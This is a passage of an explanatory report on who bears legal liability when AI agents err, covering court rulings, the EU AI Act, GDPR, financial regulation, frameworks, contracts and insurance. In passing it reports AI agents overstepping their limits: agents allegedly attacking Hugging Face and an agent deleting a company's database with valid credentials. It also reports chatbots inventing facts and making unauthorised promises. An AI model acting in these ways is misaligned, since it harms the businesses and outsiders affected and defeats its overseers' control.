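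The ruling also does not cover the company that built the chatbot, because Moffatt sued only the airline. It rests on the airline's carelessness, so a shop that had tested its agent thoroughly could argue that it took reasonable care and that the customer met one of the few errors left. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises this problem for negligence law as a whole, suggesting that negligence may be the wrong framework for harm that agents do to outsiders if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

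### Later decisions

A German court has since gone further than the Canadian tribunal. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable on 9 June 2026 for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams, though none of the cited sources did. Google argued, much as Air Canada had, that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Because Google both built and ran the system, the ruling does not settle how a shop and its vendor should divide a loss.

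A Chinese court reached the opposite result on different facts. According to Sixth Tone, a man named Liang asked an AI system about a university in June 2025, and it invented a campus. When he proved it wrong, it offered to compensate him and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan. The court held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding promise by itself, and that the developer had not authorised it to make one for the company. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that the court dismissed the claims in January 2026, that neither side appealed, and that Chinese courts now ask whether the provider was at fault.

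Differences in the facts help reconcile the Canadian and Chinese decisions. Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares to a paying customer. Liang was using a general assistant, which gave him information about a university that had no evident connection to the assistant's developer. He also relied partly on the chatbot's promise, whereas Moffatt claimed for money he had spent because of wrong information. A shop's refund agent is closer to Air Canada's chatbot, and the shop has authorised it to decide refunds. The case would be harder if the shop's terms said that its chatbot could not make commitments, but the chatbot kept making them.

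The most relevant American decision concerns the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, then cancelled the injunction, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026). The court held that the user was the one accessing Amazon, and that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

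The court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling may matter to companies that send agents to other firms' websites, because a court following the same reasoning could treat the company or its employee as the one accessing the site. But the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under this law and a similar California one. They left open whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as accessing the site, and did not consider negligence or other claims. They also acknowledged that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for such agents, in a passage quoted by EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief supporting Perplexity's position.

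Software vendors can sometimes be sued over decisions their products make for customers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied to many employers. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that he could sue Workday as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025 she allowed the age-discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling found that the software had discriminated. The same reasoning could apply to other vendors whose products make decisions for customers, at least where the law covers a company's agents, as it does in employment.

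### Regulators and pending cases

American regulators are relying on existing law. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes a speech on 25 September 2026 by Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency. Ferguson argued that nobody asks what to do about a tool when it follows someone's instructions, and he objected to language that makes agents sound like independent actors. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and which limits applied.

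The speech has limited legal weight because, as *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) points out, no rule, statute or court ruling backs it. Ferguson has also opposed holding a developer liable merely because somebody could misuse its product. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented from a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, but on the same day he supported one against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do.

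California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). The case may let courts say more, but none has yet ruled on the allegations. Hacking law may not fit such a case well. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm testified that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies only when a person accesses a computer intentionally. If an agent breaks in while pursuing some other goal, there may be no person who intended the access.

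Even without a new law, the incident could affect ordinary negligence claims. According to Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere*, people are likely to see attacks by agents as a foreseeable risk, and therefore to expect companies that use agents to have reasonable safeguards. A company that gave an agent administrator credentials in 2024 might have argued that nobody could have foreseen the result, but that argument would be much harder to make now.

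### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 explicitly requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design such a system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Assigning it to an employee who has eight seconds to review each refund and no access to the order record would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

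The duties in both articles don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed them. According to the law firm Steptoe, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, those listed in Annex III, from 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety rules cover, they will apply from August 2028. The Act's transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026, including the requirement that providers design chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious.

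The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that employment, education and credit assessment are among the business uses on the high-risk list. Refunding a kettle and answering a question about quarterly revenue are not on it. But the classification depends on how a company uses the agent, so the same analytics agent could become high-risk if a manager had it rank salespeople to decide whom to dismiss. By giving a general-purpose system such a purpose, the company may take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

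A company that breaks these rules can face a fine. The Act doesn't give an injured customer a new right to damages, so a court would still decide a claim for damages under ordinary contract or liability law.

### Automated decisions about people

European data-protection law already covers some decisions outside the high-risk list. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

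Closing someone's bank account or rejecting their loan is very likely significant enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, while refusing an $80 refund probably isn't. Having an employee click "approve" does not necessarily take the decision outside Article 22, because European regulators expect that person to have real influence over the result, with the authority and competence to change it.

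Article 22 of the GDPR can also apply to an agent that only analyses data. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. Read-only access would therefore not exempt an analytics agent if employees simply followed its assessments of individual customers.

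### Banks and brokers

Financial firms have stricter duties, mostly from rules written before agents existed. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reminded its members in June 2024 that its rules apply whatever technology they use. A broker therefore has a binding duty to supervise its use of generative AI, whether it built the system or bought it. FINRA's oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, suggests but does not require that firms using agents consider where to involve people, how to track what agents do and how to restrict their actions.

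Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has made banks and other financial firms fully responsible for meeting their obligations when they use outside technology providers. A bank can demand compensation from its vendor, but it can't avoid responsibility to its supervisor by blaming the vendor.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime connects the company's liability with an individual's accountability. Regulators can act against a named senior manager if a breach occurs in that person's area and they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. For a refund agent at a bank, that manager would need to know what the agent can do, who reviews its work and whether the reviews catch errors. Most shops have no equivalent rule, so if nobody makes a specific person responsible for the agent, the blame may fall on whoever was nearest to the error, often the employee who clicked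 "approve".

### Voluntary frameworks

Singapore published a framework specifically for agents on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2026) describes it as guidance for organisations on deploying agents responsibly. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists its four parts, which companies could apply to the refund agent as follows.

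| Part of the framework | Possible use for refunds |
|---|---|
| Assess and limit risks beforehand | Choose which refunds the agent may handle and cap each payment |
| Make people meaningfully accountable | Name a manager and decide which payments need approval |
| Use technical controls and processes | Test the agent before launch and record its tool calls |
| Enable users to act responsibly | Tell customers they are dealing with an agent and train the staff who work with it |

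Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* stresses that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework covers agents a company buys as well as ones it builds. A court might treat the framework as evidence of what a careful company does, but following it would not by itself defeat a claim.

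The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a request for advice on developing and deploying AI agents securely in *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents also wanted government guidance on putting these principles into practice. Neither document imposes any duty on companies.

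According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, both Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The PocketOS deletion is an example, since no outsider broke in and the key was valid. The definition can matter because a company's reporting duties or insurance may apply only to a "security incident".

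### Contracts and insurance

Business software contracts commonly limit the vendor's total liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous year, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. If a shop pays $30,000 a year for an agent that deletes a database worth $2 million, it can recover at most 1.5% of the loss under such a cap. The vendor usually has a similar contract with the model developer, so it may recover little from the developer. Several large developers promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but that promise doesn't cover losses from a wrong refund.

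A vendor that charges a few cents per conversation cannot reasonably insure every customer's database. Still, a low liability cap gives it less reason to prevent severe failures. A buyer with bargaining power can ask for a higher cap for specific events, such as the agent acting outside its documented permissions, and for advance notice when the vendor changes the model.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some ordinary policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard generative AI exclusions, drafted by the insurance-data company Verisk, to general liability policies. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) describes an "exclusion wave", but the organisation develops credentials for agents, so it has an interest in describing current cover as inadequate. The exclusions are optional, so a buyer has to read the policy to find out whether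 it contains one.

General liability policies mainly cover injuries, damage to physical property and a few other harms such as defamation. So a policy might have covered a chatbot's false accusation of fraud against a competitor before the exclusion, but not after it. It would probably never have paid for wrong refunds or a deleted database. For those losses, a company has to rely on its cyber or professional liability insurance, whose wording varies. In the example of the 60-day promise, an exclusion in the relevant policy would raise the shop's share of the loss from $10,000 to $28,000.

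Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. This design suits an agent whose accuracy slips from 95% to 85% after an update. It is less suited to rare disasters, because an agent can delete a database while its average accuracy stays at the level the insurer expected. Before buying such a policy, a company should ask whether one severe error would trigger it.

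### Whether it is fair to hold deployers responsible

Companies that deploy agents can object that making them pay for every error punishes them for something outside their control. They can't inspect the model's parameters or training data, and the developer may replace the model with a new version that behaves differently. Even the developer often can't explain why a model took a particular step.

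The usual reply is that the shop controls what the model can do. Brinsa distinguishes between the developer, the deployer and the user. The developer sets the agent's default behaviour, the deployer supplies the credentials, connects the data and sets transaction limits, and the user makes the request. A shop doesn't need to understand a neural network to limit refunds to $5,000 a day or to keep an agent away from its live database. Employers can't see inside their employees' heads either, but the law generally holds them responsible for mistakes those employees make at work. Heaton reports a similar argument by the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders that a company would be liable for the errors of people it hired to write its summaries, so it should be liable for an AI system's errors too.

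The comparison with employees has limits. An employer can interview several candidates and watch one of them improve, while thousands of businesses may depend on the same model and suffer from the same defect. The deployer also does not fully control permissions, since a host may not offer a key as narrow as the one PocketOS wanted. A small company may also be unable to negotiate a vendor's contract.

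These difficulties are a reason to let the shop recover money from its suppliers, but a weak reason to leave the loss with the customer, who knows even less about the model and had no say in the agent's permissions. If the shop compensates its customers first and then claims from the vendor for defects it could not have found or contained, each loss can end up with the party best placed to prevent it. The objection is strongest when a liability cap blocks the shop's claim against the vendor, which happens often.

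Full responsibility towards customers would also cost a company little if its agent were reliable. If 10 of 10,000 refund decisions are wrong and each mistake costs the shop $80 to correct, the total is $800, or eight cents per decision. If an agent could lose a bank's records, the same rule might cost the responsible company more than it owns. The company would then have a strong reason to withhold the permission that makes such a loss possible, whether or not it could see inside the model.
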